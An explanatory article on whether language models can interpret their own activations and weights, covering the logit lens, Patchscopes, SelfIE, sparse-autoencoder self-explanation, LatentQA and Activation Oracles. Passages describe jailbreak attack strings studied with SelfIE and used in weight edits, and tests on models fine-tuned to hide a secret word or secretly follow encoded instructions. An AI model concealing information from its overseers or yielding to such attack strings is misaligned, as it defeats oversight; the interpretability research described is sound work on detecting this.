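# Whether language models can interpret their own activations and weights

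## What a language model can and cannot read of itself

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it calculates a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. A chatbot writes its answers by picking one of these, adding it to the passage and repeating the calculation, perhaps several hundred times for a short reply.

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized model with 27 billion weights. Activations, also called hidden states, are temporary numbers that the model computes from its weights and the text it is processing, so they differ for every text.

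Self-interpretation means using a model to describe its own activations or weights in words. Chatbots readily answer questions about their inner workings, and the answers often sound informed. The reliability of these answers depends first on what information can reach the part of the computation that produces them.

Whether a language model can interpret its own activations and weights matters for self-modification. To change a behaviour on purpose, a system needs some account of which part of it causes that behaviour. This requirement also applies to I. J. Good's 1965 idea of a machine that designs better machines. Without such an account, a system can still try changes blindly and keep those that raise a test score, but any improvement then comes from search rather than understanding.

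### One forward pass, step by step

A forward pass is a single run of the model over a text, such as "The cat sleeps on the". Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, sets out this design in a few equations.

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token's vector (a list of numbers) in a table of weights that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. In OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers, each vector is 5,120 numbers long.

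These vectors then pass through the layers. Each token keeps one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and if *h* stands for the residual stream as it enters the layer, the two parts act in turn:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

(The formulas leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it. To remove something, a layer adds its negative, so the stream after layer 30 equals the starting vector plus everything the first 30 layers have added.

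Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head multiplies the stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of the current token, say the final "the", with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and converts the match scores into shares that add up to one. It then sums the values in proportion to their shares, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the current token's stream. If the key of "cat" matches well, the vector for "the" now carries information about the cat.

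The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, puts every resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the stream:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final token's stream into one score for each vocabulary entry, and another step converts the scores into probabilities. "Sofa" might receive 20 per cent and "roof" 9 per cent. The program picks a token and appends it, and the next forward pass begins.

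### The missing path to the weights

A model uses its weights at every step of this calculation, but almost none of them appear in it as data. Suppose a row of weights is (2, −1) and the stream holds the vector (3, 4). The layer computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 and passes on the result, 2, but not the row itself. No later layer can work out the row, because (0, 0.5) and infinitely many other rows would also have produced 2. In a real model the row has thousands of entries, and the next matrix mixes its result with thousands of others.

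There are small exceptions, because some weights enter the residual stream directly. A token's starting vector is a row of trained weights, and a bias such as *b*₂ is added to the stream unchanged. But the row for "cat" enters the stream as the model's representation of a cat, and nothing marks it as information about the model's weights.

A model has no direct access to its parameters, only to their effects, but these may be enough for some kinds of self-knowledge. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) uses the term "weight introspection" for reasoning about how parameters shape computation regardless of the current state, and compares it to a person's knowledge that they are bad at names. People learn this without inspecting their synapses. A model could learn similar facts about itself from statements in its training data, or from some trace that its habits leave in its activations, but only experiments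 can settle whether it does.

Activations are different because the architecture gives the model two ways to read them. The model's computation forms a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer, with later layers higher up. Each cell can read lower cells in its own column through the residual stream and lower cells in columns to its left through attention. It cannot read cells in higher rows. What layer 40 computes about "cat" can reach layer 41 at the next token, but it can reach layer 10 only by influencing a word the model writes, which then enters the next forward pass as ordinary text. A layer also receives only the running total in the residual stream, without a record of which component added what.

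Some newer models limit access to earlier tokens. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model in which three out of four layers keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of looking back at each one. The weights of these layers set how fast old content fades from the summary.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of an earlier activation can be recovered at later tokens. The researchers gave models lists of nine short sentences and, during the forward pass, added a vector to the residual stream at every token of one sentence, leaving the words unchanged. They then trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to identify the disturbed sentence from the activation at a later token. Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. In untrained networks with random weights, the probe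 was right 31.5 per cent of the time just after the list and 21.5 per cent after another 256 tokens. The added vector was eight times as long as a typical activation, but the result shows that the architecture alone carries traces of earlier activations forward.

A probe can sometimes find information in a model's activations that the model itself cannot report. In an early training checkpoint of OLMo 3 32B, with a strong disturbance at the first layer, the probe identified the right sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers stayed at chance. By the end of pretraining, the model answered correctly 89.6 per cent of the time. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found a similar gap in eight open models. None did better than chance when asked whether something had altered their computation, although a probe recovered the answer from the same activations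 with 75 to 95.8 per cent accuracy. Rubin and colleagues caution that even a model that correctly names the location of a disturbance need not have any wider access to its own computation, since a linear probe can find that location so easily.

### Opening a copy of one's own weights

Many models now run as agents, with software that lets them execute code and read the results. An agent with the right permissions can still load a copy of its own weights from disk like any other data. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, distinguish this from what the bare model can do without such software. They find no established evidence that the bare model can access or control its own weights, and add that the weights are orders of magnitude larger than the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

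A number like −0.01373 usually takes several tokens, but even if each weight took only one, 27 billion weights would fill about 206,000 contexts of 131,072 tokens. Reading them all at one context a minute would take 143 days, and the model would carry nothing from one context to the next except its notes.

Agents therefore run code that summarizes their weights instead of reading every weight. In Fan and colleagues' sessions, the 27-billion-weight model could run Python up to 200 times on a copy of its weights. In one session, the researchers had overwritten part of the copy with noise, and the model wrote code that computed the ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight in each of a long series of matrices. This reduced an enormous quantity of numbers to a few lines of output, in which one matrix in layer 30 had a ratio of 1,397 and no other exceeded 163.

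Ling and colleagues gave their model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, much less. It first received the names and shapes of the 318 tensors (arrays of weights) that it could edit. After it picked one or two, it received their means, standard deviations, and row and column sizes. It also received up to 64 individual values, or about one in twelve million of its roughly 800 million weights.

Whatever a language model reads from a weight file reaches it as text, which is tokenized and passes through its layers like any other input. The file holds a copy of the weights, which may differ from those of the running model. In the session with the noise, an intact model did the analysis, and every weight it read came from the damaged copy. The file can also come from a different model. Ling and colleagues built on earlier work in which GPT-6 Astra, a far larger model from OpenAI, analysed and edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B.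 In this setting, "its own weights" describes where the file came from and doesn't imply that the model has a special channel for reading them.

### Three things called self-interpretation

The phrase "a model interpreting itself" covers three activities that use different information and call for different skills.

One way a language model can report on its own state is from within a forward pass, answering a question about that state while it is still part of the computation. The information travels through the residual stream and attention. Lindsey (2026) gives an example in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. He added a vector representing text in capital letters to the activations of the company's model Claude Opus 4.1, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The model said it did, and connected the thought with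 loudness or shouting.

A model can also be asked to describe one of its own activations. Outside code copies the vector from one forward pass and feeds it into another, with a request to say what it means. Because the code chooses the layer and token, the model only has to put the vector into words and does not have to find anything in its own processing. Researchers often train a copy of the model for this task. Barez and colleagues note that most people in the field would then count the explainer as a separate model, though they admit that the line is blurry. Starting from a copy usually works better than starting from another model, presumably because the copy already represents things the same way.

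A model can also analyse a weight file with tools, as in the sessions above. This resembles data analysis and draws on the model's skill at programming and statistics and on what it has learned about neural networks from its training text.

Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. A model could analyze weight files well but be unable to report reliably on its current state, and the reverse is just as conceivable. The categories can overlap. Fan and colleagues also let their model request its activations on texts of its choice, but it received them as arrays to process in the Python session, so the work still counts as analysis of files, even though the data were activations.

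### When a self-description is evidence

Talking well about itself doesn't show that a model can examine itself, because it has learned to predict text by people, who constantly write about noticing things, hesitating and changing their minds. Later training rewards answers that users find helpful, which Barez and colleagues think can favour a convincing explanation even when the model has no access to the facts. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "I am uncertain about this answer", which a model may produce simply because such sentences follow such questions in the training data. People also often invent explanations for their own behaviour and believe them, as psychologists have known since the 1970s.

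Researchers use the word "confabulation" for a fluent self-description that does not depend on the thing it claims to describe. Ling and colleagues had a model explain every change it proposed to its weights, and one of its explanations was only that a chair costs eleven dollars, which it had copied from a maths answer elsewhere in its prompt. Most confabulations are harder to detect, and some are true. Lindsey points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its architecture.

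An introspective report is a model's statement about its internal state that depends causally on that state. Conversation alone cannot establish this dependence, because the person asking sees only the statement. Testing it requires changing the state while leaving the text alone and checking whether the answer changes. An easier check is to reword the question. If the answer reverses, as in findings cited by Barez and colleagues, it depends heavily on the wording.

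Lindsey calls the causal condition grounding, and requires three further things before he credits a model with introspective awareness. The description must be accurate. The state must also influence the description internally, so a model does not qualify if it writes about the sea, rereads its text and concludes that it is thinking about the sea. Last, the model must in some way represent that it is in the state before it says so. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the stimulation makes that word more likely. The sentence is true and the state caused it, but the model never represented that it was in that state. Lindsey concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this last condition.

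A model has privileged access when it knows something about its own states that an equally capable outside observer does not. It cannot demonstrate this by analyzing its own weight file, because another equally capable model could analyze the same file. Its reports about its activations during a forward pass might demonstrate it, but only if nobody could have reached the same answers from the input text. Experiments that test this have given mixed results.

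Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even privileged access falls short of introspection in a strong sense. Every computation in a language model runs on activations. A model uses its own hidden states to judge whether a film review is favourable, but nobody calls this introspecting on its representation of sentiment. They borrow a distinction from programming, where an ordinary program uses the values in memory and a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. For example, a one-line rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector grows longer than some threshold could detect tampering reliably. Its output would depend on the internal state, as a causal test requires, but the program would not be monitoring its own state in any richer sense.

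## Reading an activation by putting it into a new prompt (Patchscopes and SelfIE)

The cheapest way to turn an activation into words uses the model's own output matrix, which normally computes the vocabulary scores from the last layer's vector. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied this matrix to vectors from earlier layers and called the technique the logit lens, after the technical name for the scores. For the token at position *i* and layer ℓ:

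$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, h_i^{\ell})$$

Here *h* is the residual stream, *W_U* is the output matrix, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped all layers after ℓ.

nostalgebraist tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers. Where the text broke off at "an aut", some layers favoured "oreceptor" and later ones corrected this to "oregressive". The earliest layers often produced nonsense, the next ones produced words of the right grammatical kind, and by the middle of the network the model's final choice was usually near the top of the list.

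The lens can fail, because a model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer and undo the rotation at the end without changing any prediction. The lens would then show gibberish. According to nostalgebraist, GPT-2 avoids this because each layer only adds to the stream and training penalises large weights, so the model tends to keep one coordinate system and change its vectors gradually. Other models keep a single coordinate system less consistently. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) got no plausible predictions from the lens for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Their tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer, which translates that layer's vectors into the form the last layer uses.

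Even with this correction, the output is only a ranking of possible next tokens. When nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeated a phrase about plasma, the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. The model must have represented it before then in a form that the lens did not reveal.

### Patching a vector into a second prompt

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) also uses the model itself to interpret an activation, but it uses far more of the model than the output matrix. The method copies the activation into a second forward pass and needs no training.

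Four things identify the vector to inspect: a source prompt *S*, a token position *i*, a model *M* and a layer ℓ. Five more determine how to read it: a target prompt *T*, a position *i*\* in that prompt, a model *M*\*, a layer ℓ\* and a mapping *f*, which may transform the vector on the way. Patching then means replacing one vector in the second pass, where the bar marks vectors of that pass:

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

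In the simplest case, both models are the same and *f* leaves the vector unchanged. A learned mapping is useful when the models differ, since their vectors may have different lengths or use different coordinates.

Suppose the source prompt is "The firm's CEO resigned today" and the vector to inspect belongs to "CEO" at layer 20. The target prompt could be "lamp → lamp; 62 → 62; river → river; ?". The code runs the model on the source prompt and saves the vector. It then runs the model on the target prompt up to layer ℓ\*, replaces the vector at the question mark with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers as usual. Every earlier item in the target prompt is repeated after its arrow, so the natural continuation is whatever the vector at the question mark stands for. A vector from an early layer might produce "CEO", while one from a late layer, which is closer to a prediction of the next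 word, might produce "resigned".

The logit lens is the special case in which *f* changes nothing and ℓ\* is the model's last layer. No layers remain after the patch, so the vector goes straight to the output matrix and the wording of the target prompt makes no difference. The tuned lens is the same case with a trained *f*. An *f* that replaces the vector with zeros gives another established technique, used to test whether a model depends on a particular activation.

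The second pass contains none of the source text, so whatever the model says about that text must come from the single vector or from the model's own knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues claim only that the model can produce certain information from the vector with the help of its later layers, which may add information of their own. For example, if the vector for "States" in "United States" yields "New York City", the vector may encode only the country, and the reading model may have supplied the city.

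### What the method recovered

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested how early a vector determines the next word. They patched vectors from each layer of four models, with 6 to 13 billion weights each, into the repeated-token prompt and compared the resulting top word with the model's own final prediction. On 2,000 test texts, the method beat both lenses from layer 10 upwards in all four models, with a gain of up to 98 per cent in layers 18 to 22. Every method did badly in the first ten layers. The method needed no training data, while the tuned lens had learned its mappings from 10,000 texts. Using other random tokens in the demonstrations changed the results little for LLaMA2, one of the four models.

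A second experiment tested whether the vector retains specific attributes. The researchers ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia passages that mention a subject such as the United States. They copied the vector at the subject's last token into a prompt such as "The largest city in x", in place of "x". For comparison, they trained linear probes on the same vectors. The Patchscope was significantly more accurate on six of twelve relations, less accurate on one and about as accurate on the other five. The table shows the seven relations with significant differences, as percentages averaged over source layers.

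| Relation | Trained probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of a substance | 73.8 | 91.9 |
| Outside colour of a fruit | 35.5 | 71.0 |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1 | 63.8 |
| Currency of a country | 17.7 | 51.0 |
| Task done with a tool | 10.1 | 48.1 |
| Chief executive of a company | 5.0 | 47.8 |
| Broader class of an object | 65.6 | 54.8 |

The comparison favors the Patchscope. A probe can only choose among the answers in its training set, which limits it severely when almost every subject has its own answer. Six of the relations also had fewer than 40 examples each. The probe had one guess, while the Patchscope got credit if the right answer appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens, for any choice of target layer. The result still shows that a vector can evoke many attributes outside its original context, but the size of the gap depends heavily on this setup.

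The descriptions of names are more striking, because neither a probe nor a lens could have produced them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Vicuna 13B, a chat model, a target prompt that listed names with short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ended in "x". They then replaced the activation of "x" with that of the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", taken from successive layers. With layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. With layer 4 it described a title held by female sovereigns, and with layer 6 it described Diana herself. For "Alexander the Great", Pythia 12B produced Great Britain, the Great Depression and Wall Street before it identified Alexander at layer 5. These results suggest that the early layers build up a name's meaning backwards from its last token.

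They also scored these descriptions for 200 popular and 200 obscure names by their word overlap with Wikipedia's descriptions. The overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and it was much lower for obscure names.

Patching from a smaller model into a larger one sometimes improved the descriptions. With a learned linear mapping between them, Vicuna 13B generally described Vicuna 7B's vectors better than Vicuna 7B did. In the Pythia family, the smaller model already gave better descriptions than the larger one, so patching into the larger one didn't help. The researchers did not set out to test whether a model interprets its own activations better than another model can.

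Their last experiment used patching to correct wrong answers. Vicuna 13B might correctly answer who created Visual Basic and who runs Microsoft, yet fail when asked for the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script. The researchers took the vector at the end of the company's description, where the intermediate answer "Microsoft" was likely to be, and used it to replace the vector of the last word in "The current CEO of". This raised accuracy to 50 per cent, compared with 19.57 per cent when the model answered directly and 35.71 per cent when the prompt told it to think step by step.

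The test had only 46 questions, which the researchers picked from 1,104 because the model could answer both steps separately. A question counted as solved if any pair of source and target layers worked, and the method required knowing where each question splits into its two steps. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. It altered single forward passes without changing the weights.

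### SelfIE

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a similar method, *SelfIE*, at the same time. A chat model can summarise a message in its prompt, so they replaced the message with an activation. Their prompt has five placeholder tokens where the user's message would be, followed by the start of a reply in which the model offers to summarise the message. In their main experiments with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, they overwrite the vectors of all five placeholders at layer 3 with the activation to be explained, in every forward pass while the model writes its summary.

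A language model that has started a sentence will usually finish it, whether or not the vector contains anything more. If the summary reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may have held only Mount Everest. Chen and colleagues therefore give each token of the summary a relevance score, the difference that the vector makes to its probability:

$$r_j = P(t_j \mid I, t_{<j}, h) - P(t_j \mid I, t_{<j})$$

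*I* is the prompt, *t* with the index <*j* stands for the tokens of the summary so far, and *h* is the inserted vector. If "Everest" has a probability of 0.9 with the vector and 0.2 without it, it scores 0.7. If "attraction" is equally probable after "tourist" with or without the vector, it scores zero. This is a small version of the causal test for introspective reports, and it filters out words that are probable only because of the preceding text. It can show that a word depends on the vector, but not that the word describes the vector correctly.

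The main accuracy check for SelfIE used TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures. Each test passage described a series of actions that left an object in one of two states, such as open or closed. The researchers extracted the vector at the object's last mention and had the model choose between the two states. SelfIE recovered the right state 60 to 80 per cent of the time, with better results from later source layers, and roughly matched a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the readings were informative but far from dependable.

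The smaller 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of the model did worse, mostly because they more often ignored the instruction and gave an answer other than the two options. They did this in 27.17 and 17.68 per cent of cases, compared with 3.84 per cent for the 70-billion-weight version. Once the researchers removed those answers, the three sizes were about equally accurate.

Chen and colleagues also used SelfIE to explain individual failures. They applied it to an attack string, which is text that gets a model to answer questions it would normally refuse. Early-layer vectors at the string's exclamation marks produced descriptions of urgency, and later-layer ones produced descriptions of a user in crisis. When the model invented a career in psychiatry for a fictitious McQueen, intermediate readings mentioned Scotland and a doctor named McLean. These explanations are plausible, but nobody checked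 them against an independent analysis of the computation.

### Changing a layer through its descriptions

SelfIE also provides a way to change the model. In what Chen and colleagues call supervised control, they look for a vector that the model describes in the way they want, then train a single layer to produce that vector in place of its usual output. If *v* is the wanted vector and *f* now stands for the layer with weights θ, gradient descent minimises the squared difference between *v* and the layer's output at position *i*:

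$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \bigl(v - f_\theta(h^{\ell-1})_i\bigr)^2$$

They tried this on 844 facts that the model knew, replacing each with a false one. The edited model gave the new answer to 58.4 per cent of the original questions and 36.1 per cent of rephrased ones, and still answered 90.4 per cent of unrelated questions correctly. ROME, an established method for editing facts, scored 51.0, 33.3 and 94.9 per cent on the same measures, but they could use it only on the last five layers because computing gradients in so large a model is computationally demanding.

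A test on ethical preferences had a better control. Prompts told the model to value humans above aliens, and it did so in all 100 unseen scenarios. After two updates to layer 6, aimed at a vector that the model described in terms of equality, it valued both equally in 96. After the same procedure with randomly chosen vectors, it still put humans first in 95. The result therefore depended on the choice of vector, which the researchers had made using SelfIE's descriptions.

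Reinforcement control does without a target vector. The model describes a vector *h* from the chosen layer, and an evaluator gives the description a reward *R* of +1 or −1, which enters the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -R\,\frac{h^{\top}\,\mathrm{sg}(h)}{\lVert \mathrm{sg}(h)\rVert^{2}}$$

where sg(*h*) is the same vector treated as a constant. A negative reward makes gradient descent push the layer's output away from its present direction, and a positive one strengthens it. Chen and colleagues used a single question, about how to build a petrol bomb, and had LLaMA itself judge whether each description contained harmful objects. After eight updates to layer 15, the success rate of an attack string on 388 other harmful requests fell from 89.06 to 4.4 per cent. The model still answered 95.85 per cent of the 844 factual questions correctly.

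LLaMA supplied the activations, the descriptions and the judgements used to change its own weights. Humans chose the layer, the question and the reward rule, and gradient descent computed the weight changes. The drop in harmful answers is only weak evidence that the descriptions were accurate, because a reward can be useful if it tends to be lower when harmful content is present. Chen and colleagues say they erased harmful knowledge, but their figures measure the model's answers. They also found fewer harmful descriptions when they read the edited model's activations, but they used the same reader that had supplied the reward.

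### Wrong layers and wrong scales

The untrained method depends on settings that researchers can't work out in advance. In both studies, patching into a late layer of the second pass worked badly, probably because too few layers remained for the vector's content to reach the position where the model writes its answer. Chen and colleagues got their best results when they inserted the vector before layer 20. In the attribute experiment, taking the vector from a late layer also caused problems, because attributes of the current word become harder to extract as the residual stream turns into a prediction of the next word.

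A patch also leaves traces of the placeholder. If code overwrites the vector for "x" at layer 7, the vectors for "x" in layers 1 to 6 remain, and each new token can still attend to them. In the Vicuna experiment, vectors for "Paris Hilton" produced descriptions of a type of pasta at layer 1, Hilton hotels at layers 2 to 4, and the socialite at layers 5 and 6. From layer 7 on, the model instead gave a fluent, accurate description of the placeholder, saying that it stood for a variable or concept. These traces could also explain why the descriptions' overlap with Wikipedia fell after the fifth layer.

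Work on sparse autoencoders showed that the length of the inserted vector matters as much as the layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Ideally each direction, called a feature, stands for one recognisable concept. The usual way to label features, known as auto-interp, is to collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and have a large language model look for what they have in common. In 2024, *Self-explaining SAE features*, a project mentored by Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, instead inserted the feature's direction into the model under study, at the token "X" in a question about the meaning of the word "X".

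Unlike a copied activation, a feature has a direction but no length of its own, so the experimenter has to choose a scale. At low scales the model gave a range of contradictory explanations, probably because the signal was too weak to affect the answer. At high scales it gave generic phrases about a word that refers to something specific. The project tried to find the right scale automatically by measuring the feature's similarity to the residual stream at the end of the prompt, at layer 16, and the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. This uncertainty often dipped at the scales that gave the best explanations. Neither measurement was reliable alone, and a weighted combination worked better.

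They tested the method on features from layer 6 of Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. They used Llama 70B to compare the explanations with existing auto-interp labels, and it rated the two as agreeing for about 51 per cent of features, or 54 per cent when it was given only the three explanations with the highest combined scores. The researchers then examined 100 features on which the two methods had disagreed under the first set-up. By a forgiving standard, self-explanation had found a correct meaning for 68 of them and auto-interp for 44, while by a stricter standard the counts were 59 and 60. This doesn't show that self-explanation is better than auto-interp at its best, because the researchers judged their own method and the auto-interp labels came from a simplified procedure that used the comparatively weak GPT-3.5.

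Features tied to spelling show the limits of the method. One feature responded only to words that begin with "Char". When the researchers asked for its meaning, the model gave answers such as a gift, presumably from "charity", and something pleasant or charming. The answers make some sense in hindsight, but no one could have inferred the feature from them. Prompting the model to repeat "X" instead of defining it helped somewhat. A reader of the post noticed that explanations at high scales drifted towards letters of the alphabet, and concluded that the model was still picking up the letter X. With a shorter prompt and a neutral marker for unknown text in place of X, the reader got the exact token about 80 per cent of the time.

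### When the model's own associations win

When a model interprets a vector, its answer can reflect what it learned in training rather than what the vector encodes. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithful-Patchscopes* with unusual combinations, such as "Here is a purple broccoli". A model's vector for "broccoli" in that sentence should encode the colour purple, but when the researchers patched it into a question asking whether the colour of "x" was green or purple, models often answered "green".

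They built a larger test from objects for which the models already had a strong colour preference. For each object, they found the two colours that occurred with it most often in a collection of text that approximates LLaMA's training data, and always used the less common one in the source prompt. In four models with up to 8 billion weights, the answer matched the prompt's colour in only 23 to 48 per cent of cases, although there were just two colours to choose from. This was 11.84 to 28.47 percentage points lower than for objects without a strong preference, with an average drop of 18.84. Frequency in the text was part of the cause. In the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2, a larger gap between the two colours' frequencies made a biased answer much more likely, though it predicted individual cases only modestly.

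The bias was worse in some other categories. When the source prompt used the less expected gender for a name or occupation, Llama 3 8B never output that gender. The researchers tried to fix the bias by adding instructions to the prompt, fine-tuning and steering activations, but none of these helped consistently.

Their own correction compares two sets of scores for the next token. One set, *l*(*T*), comes from the prompt with the patched vector. The other, *l*(*T*\*), comes from the same prompt with the ordinary word "broccoli" in place of the vector, and so reflects only what the model already associates with broccoli. The corrected score is

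$$(1+\alpha)\,l(T) - \alpha\,l(T^*)$$

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the patched prompt gives "green" a score of 5 and "purple" 4, while the ordinary word gives 6 and 2. With α = 1, "green" ends up at 2 × 5 − 6 = 4 and "purple" at 2 × 4 − 2 = 6, so the answer changes to purple. The vector had raised purple and lowered green, just not by enough to overcome the prior preference.

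The more stable of the correction's two versions raised accuracy on colours from 39 to 72 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B and from 48 to 73 per cent for Qwen3 4B, but Llama 2 7B reached only 49 per cent. The less expected answer was always correct in the main tests, so they do not measure how often the correction would make a correct answer wrong, for example by changing "green" to "purple" when the broccoli is green.

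Associations can also produce answers that are right for the wrong reason. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared Patchscopes and a trained reader with a baseline that had no access to the inspected model's state, and neither method outperformed it. This casts doubt especially on high scores for attribute extraction, because a reader that can identify the country may need nothing else from the vector to name its largest city. The purple broccoli example is a better test because general knowledge gives the wrong answer.

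The 2024 experiments used models that are now several generations old, but Gong and colleagues found the same bias in a Qwen3 model from 2025. Researchers who want descriptions of activations now often train the model that reads them instead of relying on a well-chosen prompt. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still inserts an SAE feature's direction into the model, but fine-tunes the layers after the insertion to explain the feature. The fine-tuned model could describe features it had not seen in training, including features from separately trained autoencoders. With a small adapter, it could also describe features from other models.

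## Training a model to describe activations

Patchscopes and SelfIE use a model that has not been trained to interpret vectors from its own middle layers when they are inserted where a word normally goes. Training can accustom a model to such input, but nobody can look up what an activation means to provide examples of correct descriptions. Researchers get around this either by producing activations whose content they already know and using that content as the correct answer, or by rewarding any description from which another model can reconstruct the activation.

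### Questions with planted answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a model to answer questions about a prompt from the activations that the prompt produced. They put an instruction before an ordinary message, ran the model under study on the combined text and saved its activations. A GPT model wrote questions and answers about the instruction. The researchers then inserted the activations into a copy of the model under study and fine-tuned the copy to give those answers.

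*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reprints an item from this dataset. A user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The assistant agrees, and the user then asks whether it would like to discuss any thought-provoking idea. The reader receives activations from this exchange and must say how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer mentions paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

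Fine-tuning teaches the copy to describe an inserted vector, which untrained methods could only encourage through prompting. Barez and colleagues question how well this skill carries over to activations unlike those in the training set. The trained copy might also succeed by recovering the words of the instruction from the activations, then answering as it would about any text. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA as a baseline from its released code and checkpoint. The paper draws no conclusion about trained methods from this failure, because a broken baseline would have unfairly favored its own method.

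### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used the same idea with much more varied training data. Their reader is a copy of the target model plus a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and they trained only the adapter. They built readers for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5.

The roughly one million training examples are of three kinds:

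- Questions about an instruction, from the LatentQA dataset, such as what tone the assistant takes.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
- Context prediction, where the reader gets the activations of 1 to 20 neighbouring tokens and has to write up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. The text itself supplies the answer, so researchers can make as many of these examples as they like.

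Each prompt to the reader contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. For three activations from layer 18 of a film review, it would consist of "Layer 18:", three question marks and "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the reader's second layer, the code adds the activations to the vectors at the placeholders:

$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

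Here *h* is the placeholder's vector and *v* is the activation from the target model. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 200, the code shrinks *v* to length 10 before adding it. Every activation therefore enters at a similar strength, which avoids the search for a good scale that made untrained readers fragile. LatentQA replaced the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it, but Karvonen and colleagues found that replacement made activations grow excessively during training.

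Their hardest tests involved models that had learned something in fine-tuning and would not reveal it. In one, each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The researchers asked these models for the secret, collected activations during their evasive replies, and then asked the oracle directly. It named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On another test, in which a Llama model secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method.

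The reader in the secret-word test was tuned from the original Gemma model, which had not had the secret-word training. Its own weights could not have supplied the word, so its advantage over the earlier methods must come from the activations. It was still wrong about four times in five. Methods that use only a model's text output, such as having it complete a sentence that begins "The secret is", also remained competitive, though the oracles matched or beat the best of them on two of the three secret-keeping tests.

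Karvonen and colleagues used fictional people to test whether a reader does more than recover the input text. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented personas, each with a favourite food, a country of origin and four other attributes. The prompt then gave only a name, so reconstructing the prompt would not reveal the person's favourite food. In earlier work by another group, LatentQA readers had scored barely above chance on a test of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues got about 14 per cent with open models, compared with 5 per cent without training. The Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle reached 35 per cent, although versions with less varied training did about as well.

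These scores are hard to judge because no one knows how much of the biography is in the activations. The fine-tuned models answered over 80 per cent of open questions about the personas correctly but scored near chance on yes-or-no versions, so their knowledge may be fragile.

More varied training generally helped. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the best score came from training on all three kinds of example. In a controlled comparison on Qwen3-8B, the researchers kept the number of examples at 400,000 and used 60 per cent of them for context prediction. Most scores rose, even though the reader was trained on fewer questions with written answers.

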